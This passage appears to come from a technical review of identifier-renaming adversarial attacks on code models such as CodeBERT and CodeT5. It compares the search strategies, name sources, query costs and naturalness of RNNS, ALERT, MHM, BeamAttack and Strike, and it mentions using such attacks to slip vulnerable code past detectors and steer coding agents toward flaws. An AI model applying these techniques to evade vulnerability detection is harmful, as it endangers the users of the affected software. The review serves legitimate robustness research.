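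A third round would start from a step of (0, 3). The average becomes 0.8 × (0, 0.8) + 0.2 × (0, 3) = (0, 1.24), which puts the seed at (20, 8.24).

This example follows the paper's description, in which $p$ is the best name from the previous round. The paper's pseudocode instead updates $p$ whenever a name sets a new low, even within a round. Since `num` and then `size` both set new lows in round 1, RNNS would, under the pseudocode, measure the step from `num` to `size`, which is half as long. The seed would then be (20, 4.4), and RNNS would test `total` and `num` after all.

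A bigger problem arises if no name in the first round lowers the probability. The step is then zero, so the seed doesn't move, and the published pseudocode would test the same 60 names in every remaining round. *RNNS* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same paper, avoids this by going to the next variable as soon as a round brings no improvement. The preprint also starts each variable with 60 randomly chosen permitted names and uses the full length of the first step instead of a fifth. The two versions report identical results for the smoothed search, but their descriptions can't both match the code that produced those results.

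### Does the last step predict the next one?

Write $g(e)$ for the probability of the correct label when the variable's name has vector $e$. If $g$ is smooth, a small change $d$ has roughly the effect

$$g(e + d) \approx g(e) + \nabla g(e) \cdot d$$

where $\nabla g(e)$ is the gradient, which RNNS can't see. If the step $\Delta$ lowered the probability, and the gradient is much the same at the new name, another step in the same direction should lower it again. In the `len` example this works because the probability falls steadily as the second coordinate rises.

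With real names, moving further in a direction that helped the attack may not keep helping. The encoder places names close together when they appear in similar code, but the victim's output also depends on its fine-tuning. Suppose a detector has learned to associate the name `pkt` with safe functions because `pkt` happened to appear in many of them. Renaming a variable to `pkt` would then help the attacker, but names further in the same direction wouldn't, because the association is specific to `pkt`.

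The best of 60 names also differs from the previous name in many ways unrelated to the drop in probability. A step repeats all those differences along with the useful one. Averaging several steps should cancel some of the irrelevant differences, but there are only five steps at most to average.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the prediction adds by running the attack with three kinds of seed. These are averages over 18 victim models:

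| Seed | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Best name plus smoothed step | 68.2% | 734 |
| Best name plus latest step | 68.2% | 784 |
| Best name alone | 67.7% | 795 |

Searching near the best name so far works almost as well as predicting a direction with the smoothed step. Adding that step raised the success rate by less than half a percentage point on average, and raised it on only 10 of the 18 models. It cut queries by about 8%, but more than three quarters of that reduction came from two models. On one of them, the CodeT5 vulnerability detector, queries fell from 892 to 344 while the success rate hardly changed. On the other 16 models, the reduction was only 2%.

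### Results on 18 models

The 18 victims are CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each fine-tuned on six datasets. Four are the usual ones. The other two, Python800 and C1000, are like Java250 but have 800 and 1,000 contest exercises. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment at least three times and reported the median. Here are the success rates and average queries for CodeBERT:

| Dataset | ALERT | MHM | RNNS |
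|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 52.29%, 1,080 | 50.51%, 862 | 69.18%, 588 |
| Clone detection | 28.67%, 2,155 | 39.66%, 972 | 46.50%, 666 |
| Authorship | 34.98%, 683 | 64.70%, 775 | 73.39%, 1,030 |
| Java250 | 50.50%, 959 | 74.03%, 962 | 75.12%, 816 |
| Python800 | 58.30%, 514 | 56.67%, 919 | 77.88%, 514 |
| C1000 | 53.50%, 525 | 59.75%, 341 | 72.96%, 538 |

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 models. It averaged 68.2%, compared with 52.7% for MHM and 49.8% for ALERT. RNNS used the fewest queries on eight models, MHM on six and ALERT on four.

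Some of RNNS's leads are narrow. On Java250 with CodeBERT, it beat MHM by about one percentage point, and on authorship with GraphCodeBERT, its lead of 4.9 points amounts to five files out of 102. Its largest lead was in clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, where it succeeded on 41.28% of pairs while the other two attacks succeeded on about 10%.

When attacking CodeBERT on authorship attribution, RNNS used about 50% more queries than ALERT and 33% more than MHM, though it succeeded more than twice as often as ALERT.

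The query counts look doubtful. In clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, MHM failed on over 90% of pairs but averaged only 491 queries. A failed MHM attack can take around 3,000 queries, so either the averages exclude failures or MHM was allowed fewer queries here than in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

The vulnerability results may also slightly overstate RNNS's performance, because Zhang and colleagues tuned its settings, including the smoothing rate and both limits, on that dataset.

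In successful attacks, RNNS renamed about 3.6 variables on average, fewer than MHM or ALERT. In one Java250 program, RNNS only had to change `b` to `h`, while ALERT needed two renamings and MHM renamed nearly every variable, including `ans`, which became `number_array`.

Zhang and colleagues also used two attacks on ordinary text as minor baselines. One uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of modified texts towards the best versions found by each member and by the whole group. The other uses locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar inputs so that the attack can query one and apply the result to the rest. Neither was designed for code, so beating them, even by a large margin, would count for less than beating ALERT or MHM. Swarm search may do better when adapted to code. *HogVul*, a 2026 attack on vulnerability detectors, uses it to coordinate changes to names with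 changes to syntax.

### Removing the limits

Zhang and colleagues also ran RNNS without its limits on similarity and length. The success rate rose on all 18 models, by an average of 6.8 percentage points. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 8.35 points, but its results show 18.35, for authorship with CodeBERT:

| Victim | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, authorship | 73.39%, 1,030 queries | 91.74%, 448 queries |
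| CodeT5, authorship | 71.79%, 970 queries | 88.88%, 621 queries |
| CodeT5, Java250 | 63.80%, 1,049 queries | 75.52%, 911 queries |
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 69.18%, 588 queries | 72.29%, 591 queries |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 46.50%, 666 queries | 50.66%, 956 queries |

This helps explain why the authorship attack needed so many queries. The pool of names for that task comes from only a few hundred files, but it was large enough for a 91.74% success rate once the limits were removed. With the limits in place, RNNS probably tried many names that were too similar to the originals to hide the author's style.

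Removing the limits usually reduced the number of queries too, because the attack succeeded sooner. The attack used more queries on four models, and the increase was largest for CodeBERT on clone detection.

### Why RNNS beats ALERT

RNNS and ALERT differ in almost every part:

| | ALERT | RNNS |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Hides each occurrence | Tries 16 test names |
| Source of names | Masked language model | Variables in the dataset |
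| Names per variable | Up to 30 per occurrence | Up to 360, in rounds of 60 |
| Search | One greedy pass, then a genetic algorithm | Up to six rounds per variable |

The comparison therefore can't show which difference matters most. Predicting a direction is the most distinctive part of RNNS, but on vulnerability detection with CodeBERT it accounts for less than two of the 17 percentage points by which RNNS beat ALERT. Without the predicted step, RNNS still succeeded on 67.37% of functions.

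The ranking probably isn't the main reason either, since the order of variables made little difference to success in Wen and colleagues' benchmark. Their version of RNNS leaves out the seeds, so the benchmark doesn't measure what the seeds add. The pool and the number of names are therefore the most likely explanations. ALERT also favours names that look natural, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge makes it somewhat less successful.

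A useful control would draw 60 permitted names at random from the same pool in each round. If that did as well as RNNS, the benefit would come from having many real names to try, and searching near the best one would add nothing. The version that uses only the best name as its seed doesn't test this, because it still searches among that name's neighbours.

Zhang and colleagues list several limitations of their method. A small pool with little variety can lower the success rate. The search is partly random, can't target a particular wrong label, and doesn't return to an earlier point when the probability rises. They suggest that also changing the program's structure would raise the success rate, but that the fixed patterns of such changes would make the attack easier to detect.

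ITGen, a 2025 attack from *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, is also designed to use information from failed attempts. It represents each modified program as a string of bits instead of following one name's vector. Bayesian optimisation then fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the most promising programs to test next.

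## How much does the source of names change success, cost and naturalness?

Attacks that take their names from different sources usually search differently too, so their success rates don't show how good the names are. Wen and colleagues varied only the names. They ran each search with random strings of characters, with names from a masked language model, and with code-similarity names, which hardly change the embedding of the whole program. These are the success rates of greedy search, averaged over CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5:

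| Names | Authorship | Clone detection | Problem classification | Vulnerability detection | Average | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 50.61% | 3.72% | 58.98% | 69.41% | 45.68% | 6,112 |
| Masked-model names | 52.07% | 15.16% | 52.15% | 61.19% | 45.14% | 24,916 |
| Code-similarity names | 62.83% | 11.77% | 63.19% | 66.14% | 50.98% | 34,353 |

On average, random strings succeeded as often as names from a masked language model and needed about a quarter as many queries. Names chosen by code similarity had a success rate more than five points higher than either.

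The ranking of the name sources depends heavily on the task, which the averages don't show. Random strings did best in vulnerability detection but hardly ever worked in clone detection, where masked-model names did best. Without clone detection, random strings would average 59.7%, masked-model names 55.1% and code-similarity names 64.1%. According to the paper's conclusion, code-similarity names have an advantage over masked-model names in clone detection, but that is the only task where they did worse.

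Wen and colleagues suggest that clone detectors rely more on the characters in names than on the meaning of the code, but random strings change every character and still fail. The filter may matter more, because a name that barely moves one program's embedding is unlikely to change whether the detector judges two programs alike. Random strings can't make two unrelated methods look alike, because they have nothing in common with the names in the other method. Real clones often use different names already, so the detector may have learned to ignore mismatched names. Nobody has tested either explanation.

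The source of names also matters less than the search method. Random search using random strings as names succeeded on 26.19% of programs, 19 percentage points below greedy search with the same kind of names.

The benchmark's largest gap between name sources, 42.9 points, is misleading. On the authorship task, the benchmark's version of CodeAttack succeeded on 17.11% of files with random strings and 60.03% with code-similarity names. But CodeAttack rejects renamings that change the program too much, so it probably discarded most of the random strings without trying them on the model.

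### How much comes from the number of names?

The pools differ in size as well as in source. Wen and colleagues kept 30 masked-model names per variable but 90 code-similarity names, and a larger pool helps a greedy search even if the names in it are no better. If each name had an independent chance $p$ of changing the label, the chance that at least one of $k$ names works would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

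If each name independently has a probability $p = 0.02$ of changing the model's prediction, the chance that at least one works is 45% with 30 names and 84% with 90. Real names aren't independent, since if `total` doesn't change the prediction, `sum` probably won't either. The true gain from using 90 names instead of 30 is therefore much smaller, though it could easily be five or six percentage points.

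Greedy search, which tries every name in the pool, gained 8.9 points when it switched from masked-model names to code-similarity names. Most of that gain probably comes from trying three times as many names. MHM, the attack that samples renamings at random, normally draws about 30 names per round whatever the pool size, and its success rate rose only from 45.9% to 46.9% with the same switch, leaving out clone detection. This rough comparison isn't conclusive, because MHM sometimes accepts a bad renaming, which could hide a real difference in the quality of the names.

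Pool size can't explain clone detection, where the larger pool did worse with both attacks.

The random strings are harder to judge because Wen and colleagues don't report how many they allowed per variable. MHM needed 42% as many queries with random strings as with masked-model names, while greedy search needed 25%. Random strings seem to succeed sooner, but part of the reduction in greedy search may come from having fewer candidate names to try.

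Under greedy search, code-similarity names took 38% more queries on average than masked-model names. The ratio was 1.41 in clone detection and 1.65 in problem classification. Wen and colleagues call the difference negligible and give 1.38 as the largest ratio, in clone detection, but 1.38 is the ratio of the two averages.

### RNNS and greedy search with the same names

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, RNNS succeeded on 68.2% of programs and ALERT on 49.8%. That lead almost disappears in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, where every search gets the same names. With masked-model names, RNNS succeeded on 45.76% of programs and greedy search on 45.14%. With code-similarity names, the rates were 51.70% and 50.98%, and with random strings, greedy search was ahead by 0.06 percentage points.

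The small advantage with masked-model names varied by task. RNNS gained 2.2 points in clone detection and 1.4 in vulnerability detection, but lost 1.3 in authorship attribution.

The benchmark leaves out RNNS's search seeds, but those had added less than half a point, so RNNS's lead over ALERT probably came from its larger pool of real names.

A good pool still needs a suitable search. Zhang and colleagues gave RNNS's pool to two attacks designed for ordinary text, one based on particle swarms and the other on locality-sensitive hashing. These are the success rates against CodeBERT:

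| Attack | Names | Vulnerability detection | Authorship | Java250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNS | Real names from the dataset | 69.18% | 73.39% | 75.12% |
| Particle swarm | Same pool as RNNS | 63.63% | 52.29% | 47.30% |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | Same pool as RNNS | 26.62% | 19.26% | 31.58% |
| ALERT | Masked-model names | 52.29% | 34.98% | 50.50% |

The particle swarm beat ALERT on two of the three tasks but used about four to six times as many queries. The hashing attack used fewer than 460 queries per program but did much worse than ALERT, even with the same names that RNNS used successfully.

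### What real names chosen at random add

Because Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same names as ALERT, their success rates don't show how much an attacker gives up by using natural names. Zhang and colleagues later ran MHM with names from its own fixed vocabulary. In vulnerability and clone detection, their CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT victims have exactly the same accuracies as those in the 2022 paper, and ALERT's success rates in the two papers are within three points of each other. That makes it reasonable to compare MHM across them:

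| Victim and task | ALERT, 2022 | ALERT, 2023 | MHM with ALERT's names, 2022 | MHM with its own names, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 53.62% | 52.29% | 35.66% | 50.51% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 27.79% | 28.67% | 20.05% | 39.66% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 76.95% | 74.29% | 55.17% | 75.19% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 7.96% | 10.40% | 3.42% | 9.58% |

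MHM's success rate was 6 to 20 points higher with its own names in all four cases, and it nearly doubled in clone detection with CodeBERT. Random strings did very poorly in clone detection, so choosing real names at random is different from choosing letters at random. Other MHM settings may also have differed between the two papers, so the exact gains are uncertain.

### Five attacks compared

Du and colleagues compared four renaming attacks and StyleTransfer, which leaves names alone and makes other changes, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops or adding log statements. The table averages the results for CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART:

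| Attack | Names | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation | Average | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random | 45.6% | 37.3% | 90.6% | 57.83% | 1,614 | 4.39 |
| WIR-Random | Random | 33.6% | 17.8% | 64.9% | 38.77% | 213 | 0.52 |
| ACCENT | Nearest neighbours | 32.3% | 30.4% | 46.6% | 36.40% | 160 | 2.75 |
| ALERT | Masked model | 10.1% | 8.8% | 42.2% | 20.32% | 1,946 | 4.31 |
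| StyleTransfer | None | 0.5% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 12.12% | 446 | 14.72 |

Du and colleagues conclude that random names are the most effective. WIR-Random succeeded almost twice as often as ALERT and used about a ninth as many queries, which seems to strongly support their conclusion.

But the attacks differ in more than where they get new variable names. Most of the difference in queries may come from ALERT's genetic stage, which runs when greedy search fails. That stage can only raise ALERT's success rate, though, which makes the low rate more surprising.

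Some of that low success may be because ALERT doesn't change method names, which matter a great deal in summarisation. ALERT also did unusually badly in this comparison. Against CodeBERT in clone detection, it succeeded on 14.48% of pairs, about half its rate in the other two papers, even though Du and colleagues used the dataset that Yang and colleagues had prepared.

WIR-Random and ACCENT are a better pair to compare because both rank the identifiers, replace each one at most once, and had 30 candidates for each in this experiment. ACCENT uses similar names instead of random ones. Random names were not stronger on every task. ACCENT was far ahead in vulnerability detection on all three models, slightly behind in clone detection and far behind in summarisation.

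ACCENT made a quarter fewer queries than WIR-Random but took about five times as long to run. An attacker who pays for each query might therefore prefer ACCENT, but one with free access to the victim model would save time with WIR-Random.

### What programmers think of the names

Yang and colleagues cite a finding that the Eclipse and Mozilla projects rejected 21.7% of patches because of bad names or broken coding conventions. An attacker trying to slip vulnerable code into such a project would also have to get past human reviewers.

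Four people with computing degrees and at least four years of programming experience judged the naturalness of the new names in 100 short C functions. Each original function appeared beside an attacked version, with the changed variables highlighted. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

ALERT's names averaged 3.95 for naturalness. MHM with its own names averaged 2.18 according to the paper's introduction and 1.86 according to its results section, so ALERT is ahead by about two points either way. If the average ratings of individual functions had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error for 100 functions would be 0.1, far smaller than this gap. MHM scored only slightly below ALERT when it used ALERT's names, so the naturalness comes from the pool of candidate names and not from the search.

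The choice of functions is a bigger concern than their number. Yang and colleagues used only functions of up to 200 tokens that ALERT and both versions of MHM had attacked successfully. These are probably easy targets, on which ALERT could succeed without using its stranger candidate names. Four people are also too few to represent programmers in general.

Wen and colleagues asked three developers, each with more than five years of experience, to rate attacked programs from the authorship task. The developers gave 0 for unnatural names, 1 if it was hard to judge and 2 for natural names. The paper then converts the scores to a percentage, where a higher figure means less natural:

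| Names | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 97.22% | 97.22% | 100.0% |
| Masked-model names | 9.72% | 7.64% | 6.25% |
| Code-similarity names | 34.72% | 20.83% | 27.78% |

The paper's "detection rates" aren't the share of programs that a developer flagged. All nine percentages fit a sample of 72 programs per source. If that was the sample size, 9.72% could mean seven programs with clearly unnatural names, or 14 that were hard to judge.

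A sample of 72 is enough to separate the three sources. Code-similarity names average about 28%, with a standard error of at most five points, and masked-model names average about 8%. But the sample is too small to estimate the code-similarity figure precisely, and the developers differed on it by 14 points. All the programs were Python contest solutions, which often have short, careless names, so an odd name might stand out more in a large project.

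Code-similarity names had a success rate 10.8 points higher than masked-model names on the authorship task, but developers found them much less natural. The larger pool, which includes less likely names, may be partly responsible for this too.

In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 rate more than 50,000 successful attacks from 1 to 5. BeamAttack, which orders identifiers by the kind of statement they appear in, did best with an average of 2.33. ALERT averaged 1.94, WIR-Random 1.18 and MHM 1.16. GPT-4 gave a 2 to one attack that changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and the method name `copy` to `create`.

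GPT-4 also preferred ALERT's names to MHM's, but its average score for ALERT was two points lower than that of Yang and colleagues' human raters. Differences between the tests may explain some of the gap. GPT-4 rated Java programs of all kinds, including ones that were hard to attack, and was asked whether each name in the program seemed like an experienced programmer's choice. The human raters judged only the highlighted variables in a short function. A successful ALERT attack renames about six variables on average, and a program with five good names and one bad one like `swapBlace` might well get a low score. GPT-4 may also score the same names lower than people do.

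The attacks rank in a similar order on automatic measures. Du and colleagues counted the changed characters and compared CodeBERT's embeddings of each program before and after the attack. ALERT and ACCENT stayed closer to the original code than MHM and WIR-Random. However, the embeddings are a weak test of naturalness because ALERT uses a model of the same kind to choose its names. The average similarity was about 0.97 for every victim model, which also leaves little room to tell good names from bad ones.

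### Do odd names work because they are odd?

Du and colleagues suggest that MHM succeeds so often because its unnatural names make programs unlike the training data, and models often do badly on unfamiliar input. The results for random strings lend this some support, because strings such as `IXSfZ` beat masked-model names in vulnerability detection and problem classification even though they have no meaning that could mislead the model.

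But the cause may be the loss of the old name rather than the strangeness of the new one. The results for CodeT5 could fit either explanation. Its pretraining put special emphasis on identifiers, and random search with random strings succeeded against it on 41.81% of programs, compared with 16.03% for CodeBERT.

Odd names are neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack to succeed. In clone detection, random strings succeeded on fewer than 4% of programs. In vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, RNNS succeeded on far more functions than MHM, even though its replacements were all real variable names and were closer in length to the originals. RNNS raised the average length from 4.6 to 5.4 characters, partly because it limits length, while MHM raised it from 4.4 to 9.6.

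A direct test would compare random strings with an equally large pool of common names unrelated to the program. The common names would remove the same information without looking strange. *NameTrap* comes close to this test in its 2026 experiments on six coding agents. The agents wrote the intended security flaw 6.6% of the time with neutral names, 11.8% with random names, and 31.1% with names chosen to suggest the flaw. The higher rate for random names than for neutral ones suggests that oddness may have some effect, but meaning had a much larger one. The experiment favours meaningful names because the attacker wanted one particular flaw. An attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong answer, which a meaningless name is more likely to produce.

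## What does a wider search add when greedy search gets stuck?

On the invented function with the variables `src` and `dst`, greedy search first renames `src` to `input` and then can't get the probability of the correct label below 0.56. Renaming `src` to `origin` and `dst` to `target` would lower it to 0.45.

Here is how several searches would do on this function, with two candidate names per variable:

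| Search | Kept after the first step | Lowest probability found | Programs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, `src` first | `input` | 0.56 | 4 |
| Greedy, no ranking | `input` | 0.56 | 6 |
| Greedy, then back to `src` | `input` | 0.45 | 5 |
| Two programs kept at each step | `input` and `origin` | 0.45 | 6 |
| Every combination | – | 0.45 | 8 |

Dropping the ranking doesn't help, because `input` is the best first step. To find the working pair, a search has to keep a second option or return to a variable it has already renamed.

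### Recombining the greedy results

When greedy search fails, ALERT starts a genetic algorithm, which works like this:

1. Create one program per variable. Each has the name that greedy search chose for that variable and leaves the other variables alone.
2. Produce 64 new programs. About 70% come from crossover, which takes the names of the first few variables from one program and the rest from another. The others come from mutation, which gives one variable a random name from its pool.
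3. Keep the programs that most lower the probability of the correct label, as many as there are variables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds, or for five rounds per variable if that is more.

On the invented function, the genetic stage starts with two programs, one containing `input` and the other `target`. Crossover can combine these names, which gives 0.56 again, but only mutation can introduce `origin`. If each variable had 30 names, a mutation would have a 1 in 120 chance of picking the right program, the right variable and `origin`. Ten rounds include about 192 mutations, so the search would find `origin` and `target` together about 80% of the time, provided it always kept a program with `target`.

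Those ten rounds take up to 640 queries. Testing all 960 combinations would take only 50% more queries and would always succeed, so a genetic algorithm makes little sense for two variables. It makes more sense for ten variables, which have far too many combinations to test.

For a program with $V$ variables, the genetic stage can add up to

$$64 \times \max(10,\ 5V)$$

queries. With ten variables this is 3,200, whereas a greedy pass with 30 names per variable takes 300 plus scoring.

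Yang and colleagues report success rates with and without this stage. The last column gives the share of greedy search's failures that the genetic stage turned into successes:

| Victim model | Task | Greedy only | With genetic stage | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 49.42% | 53.62% | 8% |
| CodeBERT | Clone detection | 23.20% | 27.79% | 6% |
| CodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 30.28% | 35.78% | 8% |
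| GraphCodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 71.98% | 76.95% | 18% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Clone detection | 6.75% | 7.96% | 1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 46.79% | 61.47% | 28% |

With the wider search, the average rose from 34.30% to 39.06% on CodeBERT and from 42.17% to 48.79% on GraphCodeBERT. Much of the GraphCodeBERT gain comes from 16 authorship files. Without the authorship task, that model's average gain would be about three points.

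The extra successes required many more queries. Greedy search alone made 82.57% fewer queries than MHM, and the full attack made 49.62% fewer. If both figures use the same MHM runs as their baseline, adding the genetic stage nearly tripled the number of queries.

### Keeping several partial renamings

BeamAttack, from Du and colleagues, searches more widely from the start. It groups identifiers by kind of statement and goes through the groups in a fixed order. For clone detection, the order is `for`, `if`, `try`, the method's name and parameters, `throw`, `return`, and then everything else.

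BeamAttack uses beam search within each group of identifiers. It keeps two partly renamed programs at each step in clone detection, three in vulnerability detection and five in summarisation. For each program kept, it tries 30 names for every identifier in the group not yet renamed. With $b$ programs and $m$ remaining identifiers, a step takes up to $30bm$ queries. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, seven identifiers appear in `for` statements. The first step starts with one program and could take up to 210 queries. The second, with two programs and six remaining identifiers, could take up to 360.

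BeamAttack differs from ALERT in two other useful ways. It generates new candidate names after each renaming, so they suit the partly renamed program. After the last group, it revisits the identifiers it has renamed, in case a name it rejected earlier now works better. On the invented function, this final pass would find `origin` even if the attack kept only one program at a time.

Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack with ALERT in 18 experiments, covering three models, three tasks and two datasets per task. BeamAttack had the higher success rate in all 18 and was more efficient in 15. It averaged 1,690 queries, compared with 1,920 for ALERT, and renamed about 8% of identifiers, compared with 11% for ALERT.

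The paper reports a 20.85% relative gain in success rate for BeamAttack over ALERT. ALERT averaged about 21.5%, so the gain was about 4.5 percentage points. Gains varied widely. On one summarisation dataset, BeamAttack succeeded on 44.23% of functions with CodeBERT, compared with 31.87% for ALERT. On one vulnerability dataset, the rates were 0.17% and 0.14%, a difference of about one function.

Two later papers found the opposite, with ALERT succeeding more often than BeamAttack. When Duan and colleagues ran both attacks on CodeGPT, BeamAttack succeeded on 9.62% of clone pairs and ALERT on 12.49%. On code summarization, the success rates averaged over three models were 37.26% for BeamAttack and 48.44% for ALERT. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* reports that its attack, ITGen, improved on ALERT's success rate by 47.98% and on BeamAttack's by 69.70%. If these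 are relative gains over the same experiments, ALERT's success rate was about 15% higher than BeamAttack's.

BeamAttack's advantage therefore seems to depend on the setup. Even in the original experiments, it could have come from the beam, the order of statements, the fresh names or the final pass, because Du and colleagues didn't test these separately.

### Comparing every identifier in every round

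Strike, the 2026 attack by Duan and colleagues, skips the ranking. In each round it compares all the candidate names for all the remaining identifiers, and it stops after two rounds in a row without improvement.

Each round covers one identifier fewer than the last, so with $V$ identifiers and $k$ names for each, the total number of queries after $R$ rounds is

$$k\left(RV - \frac{R(R-1)}{2}\right)$$

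With ten identifiers and 30 names for each, a search that never improves stops after two rounds and 570 queries. Going through all ten identifiers would take 1,650 queries.

Strike skips the ranking, so it isn't affected by a misleading one, such as ALERT's order for `copy_name`. But the order made little difference to success in Wen and colleagues' tests, so a better order would probably help little.

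Accepting changes that don't help, as Strike does, can matter more. Suppose a program's label changes only when both `buf_len` and `buf_size` have new names. A search that stopped the first time a rename didn't help would miss this, while Strike would go on to rename the second identifier and succeed. Strike still couldn't solve the `src` and `dst` example, because it renames each identifier at most once.

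Strike tries structural edits before it renames anything, so Duan and colleagues also tested each part alone. These success rates are averages over clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation:

| Victim model | Full attack | Renaming only | Structural edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 76.95% | 63.04% | 28.89% |
| CodeGPT | 65.86% | 53.23% | 29.31% |
| CodeT5 | 64.74% | 48.38% | 37.52% |

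Most of Strike's effect comes from renaming. On CodeGPT, ALERT averaged about 38% over the same three tasks, 15 points below Strike's renaming alone. Strike also renames functions and takes its names from real programs, and either could explain the difference. None of the ablations adds a ranking, so they don't test whether leaving it out helped.

The vulnerability results need some caution. Duan and colleagues call the dataset Juliet, a collection of test programs, but its training and test sizes, and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76%, exactly match what Yang and colleagues reported for Devign. Strike's success rate on this task was above 97% for every model, which raises the averages for the full attack.

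Duan and colleagues also tried widening the search on clone detection with CodeBERT, for example by considering more candidate names and continuing longer after a failed round. Going beyond the default settings barely raised the success rate but in some cases took two to four times as many queries.

### Different searches with the same names

The benchmark by Wen and colleagues gives each search the same candidate names, which makes it a better test of what a wider search adds. These are the success rates with masked-model names, averaged over the four tasks:

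| Search | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 | Average | Queries relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40.42% | 40.44% | 54.56% | 45.14% | 1.0 |
| PWVS | 40.44% | 41.81% | 56.14% | 46.13% | 1.3 |
| CodeAttack | 41.94% | 41.34% | 54.83% | 46.03% | 5.4 |
| Beam, two programs | 40.87% | 42.02% | 55.40% | 46.10% | 1.8 |
| Genetic | 40.33% | 52.88% | 54.63% | 49.28% | 6.2 |

Beam search gained less than a percentage point over greedy search and used 76% more queries. Genetic search gained about four points on average across the three models, but it beat greedy search only on GraphCodeBERT.

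Genetic search beat greedy search in nine of the 12 combinations of model and task. In vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, it succeeded on only 41.08% of functions, compared with 54.58% for greedy search. With CodeT5, its success rate was also lower than greedy search's in problem classification (62.97% against 69.19%) and clone detection (3.79% against 4.29%). Genetic search can miss renamings that greedy search would find, because greedy search tests every name for each variable it reaches, while a genetic algorithm relies on chance to try a particular name in a suitable program.

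In both papers, genetic search brought an unusually large gain over greedy search in authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, greedy search succeeded on 48 of 99 files and genetic search on 65. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding the genetic stage raised the number of successful attacks from 51 to 67 out of 109. An author's style is spread over many names, so hiding it may take a combination of new names that greedy search misses. That doesn't explain why the gain was much smaller with CodeBERT.

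With other names, the advantage of genetic search changed:

| Names | Greedy | Beam | Genetic | Genetic queries relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 45.68% | 47.09% | 53.22% | 21 |
| Masked-model names | 45.14% | 46.10% | 49.28% | 6.2 |
| Code-similarity names | 50.98% | 52.32% | 53.52% | 4.4 |

An attacker can gain more by adding candidate names than by searching more widely. Greedy search with 90 code-similarity names per variable had a higher success rate than genetic search with 30 masked-model names, and used less than a quarter as many queries. But developers found the code-similarity names less natural.

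### Running two searches on the same program

Wen and colleagues also paired searches, counting a program as a success if either search worked. They recommend pairing RNNS with genetic search, which had a success rate of 56.17% with masked-model names, against 47.78% for ALERT, and 61.41% with code-similarity names, against 53.38%. The leads are 8.39 and 8.03 points respectively, but Wen and colleagues swap them in the paper's text.

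The comparison isn't a fair test of RNNS against greedy search. The new pairs run two complete searches independently, while ALERT's second stage starts from the results of the first. An independent pair always does at least as well as the better of its two searches, and genetic search alone already beat this version of ALERT, 49.28% to 47.78%.

RNNS also had little to do with the gain. With masked-model names, genetic search did about as well when paired with other searches:

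| Paired with genetic search | Masked-model names | Code-similarity names |
|---|---|---|
| RNNS | 56.17% | 61.41% |
| Beam search | 56.10% | 60.59% |
| PWVS | 55.97% | 60.73% |
| CodeAttack | 56.70% | 60.19% |

The comparison lacks a control that pairs independent greedy and genetic searches. Since greedy search performs much like beam search, this pair would probably reach about 55% with masked-model names and nearly eliminate the RNNS pair's lead.

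The ALERT baseline looks doubtful as well. With masked-model names, its averages for authorship attribution and problem classification are identical to those of greedy search, at 52.07% and 52.15%. The genetic stage apparently added no successful attacks on either task, although in Yang and colleagues' experiments it added some for authorship attribution on both models.

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict these figures. ALERT can't do worse than its own greedy stage on any model, so if their averages are equal, their success rates must be equal on every model, including 49.50% for CodeBERT on problem classification. But a chart near the start shows ALERT reaching 60.47% and 70.21% on that task and model, using two unidentified sources of names. If the 60.47% is for names from the masked model, the later comparison understates ALERT's success rate by about 11 points.

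Wen and colleagues don't report query counts for the pairs. Based on their separate averages, running both searches in full would take about 7.3 times as many queries as greedy search alone. An attacker could save some queries by running the second search only when the first fails.

The pairs show that different searches get stuck on different programs. In vulnerability detection, MHM and beam search each succeeded on about 62% of functions, but at least one of them succeeded on 81.63%. If their successes were independent, the figure would be about 85%. With code-similarity names, the same pair reached 85.17%, the highest average for any pair and task in the benchmark.

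Wen and colleagues write that MHM finds more unique cases than other searches, but the advantage depends on the task. Greedy search missed 21% of MHM's successes in vulnerability detection but only about 2% in authorship attribution and problem classification. Adding MHM to beam search therefore raised the authorship success rate only from 52.07% to 53.04%.

### Other searches from 2025 and 2026

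ITGen's statistical model addresses a weakness of genetic search, which keeps its best programs but makes no further use of the ones it discards. In experiments on nine models, ITGen achieved a relative gain of 47.98% over ALERT. Duan and colleagues found a smaller gain on clone detection with CodeGPT, where ITGen succeeded on 15.47% of pairs and ALERT on 12.49%. However, ITGen used noticeably fewer queries on clone detection than either ALERT or BeamAttack.

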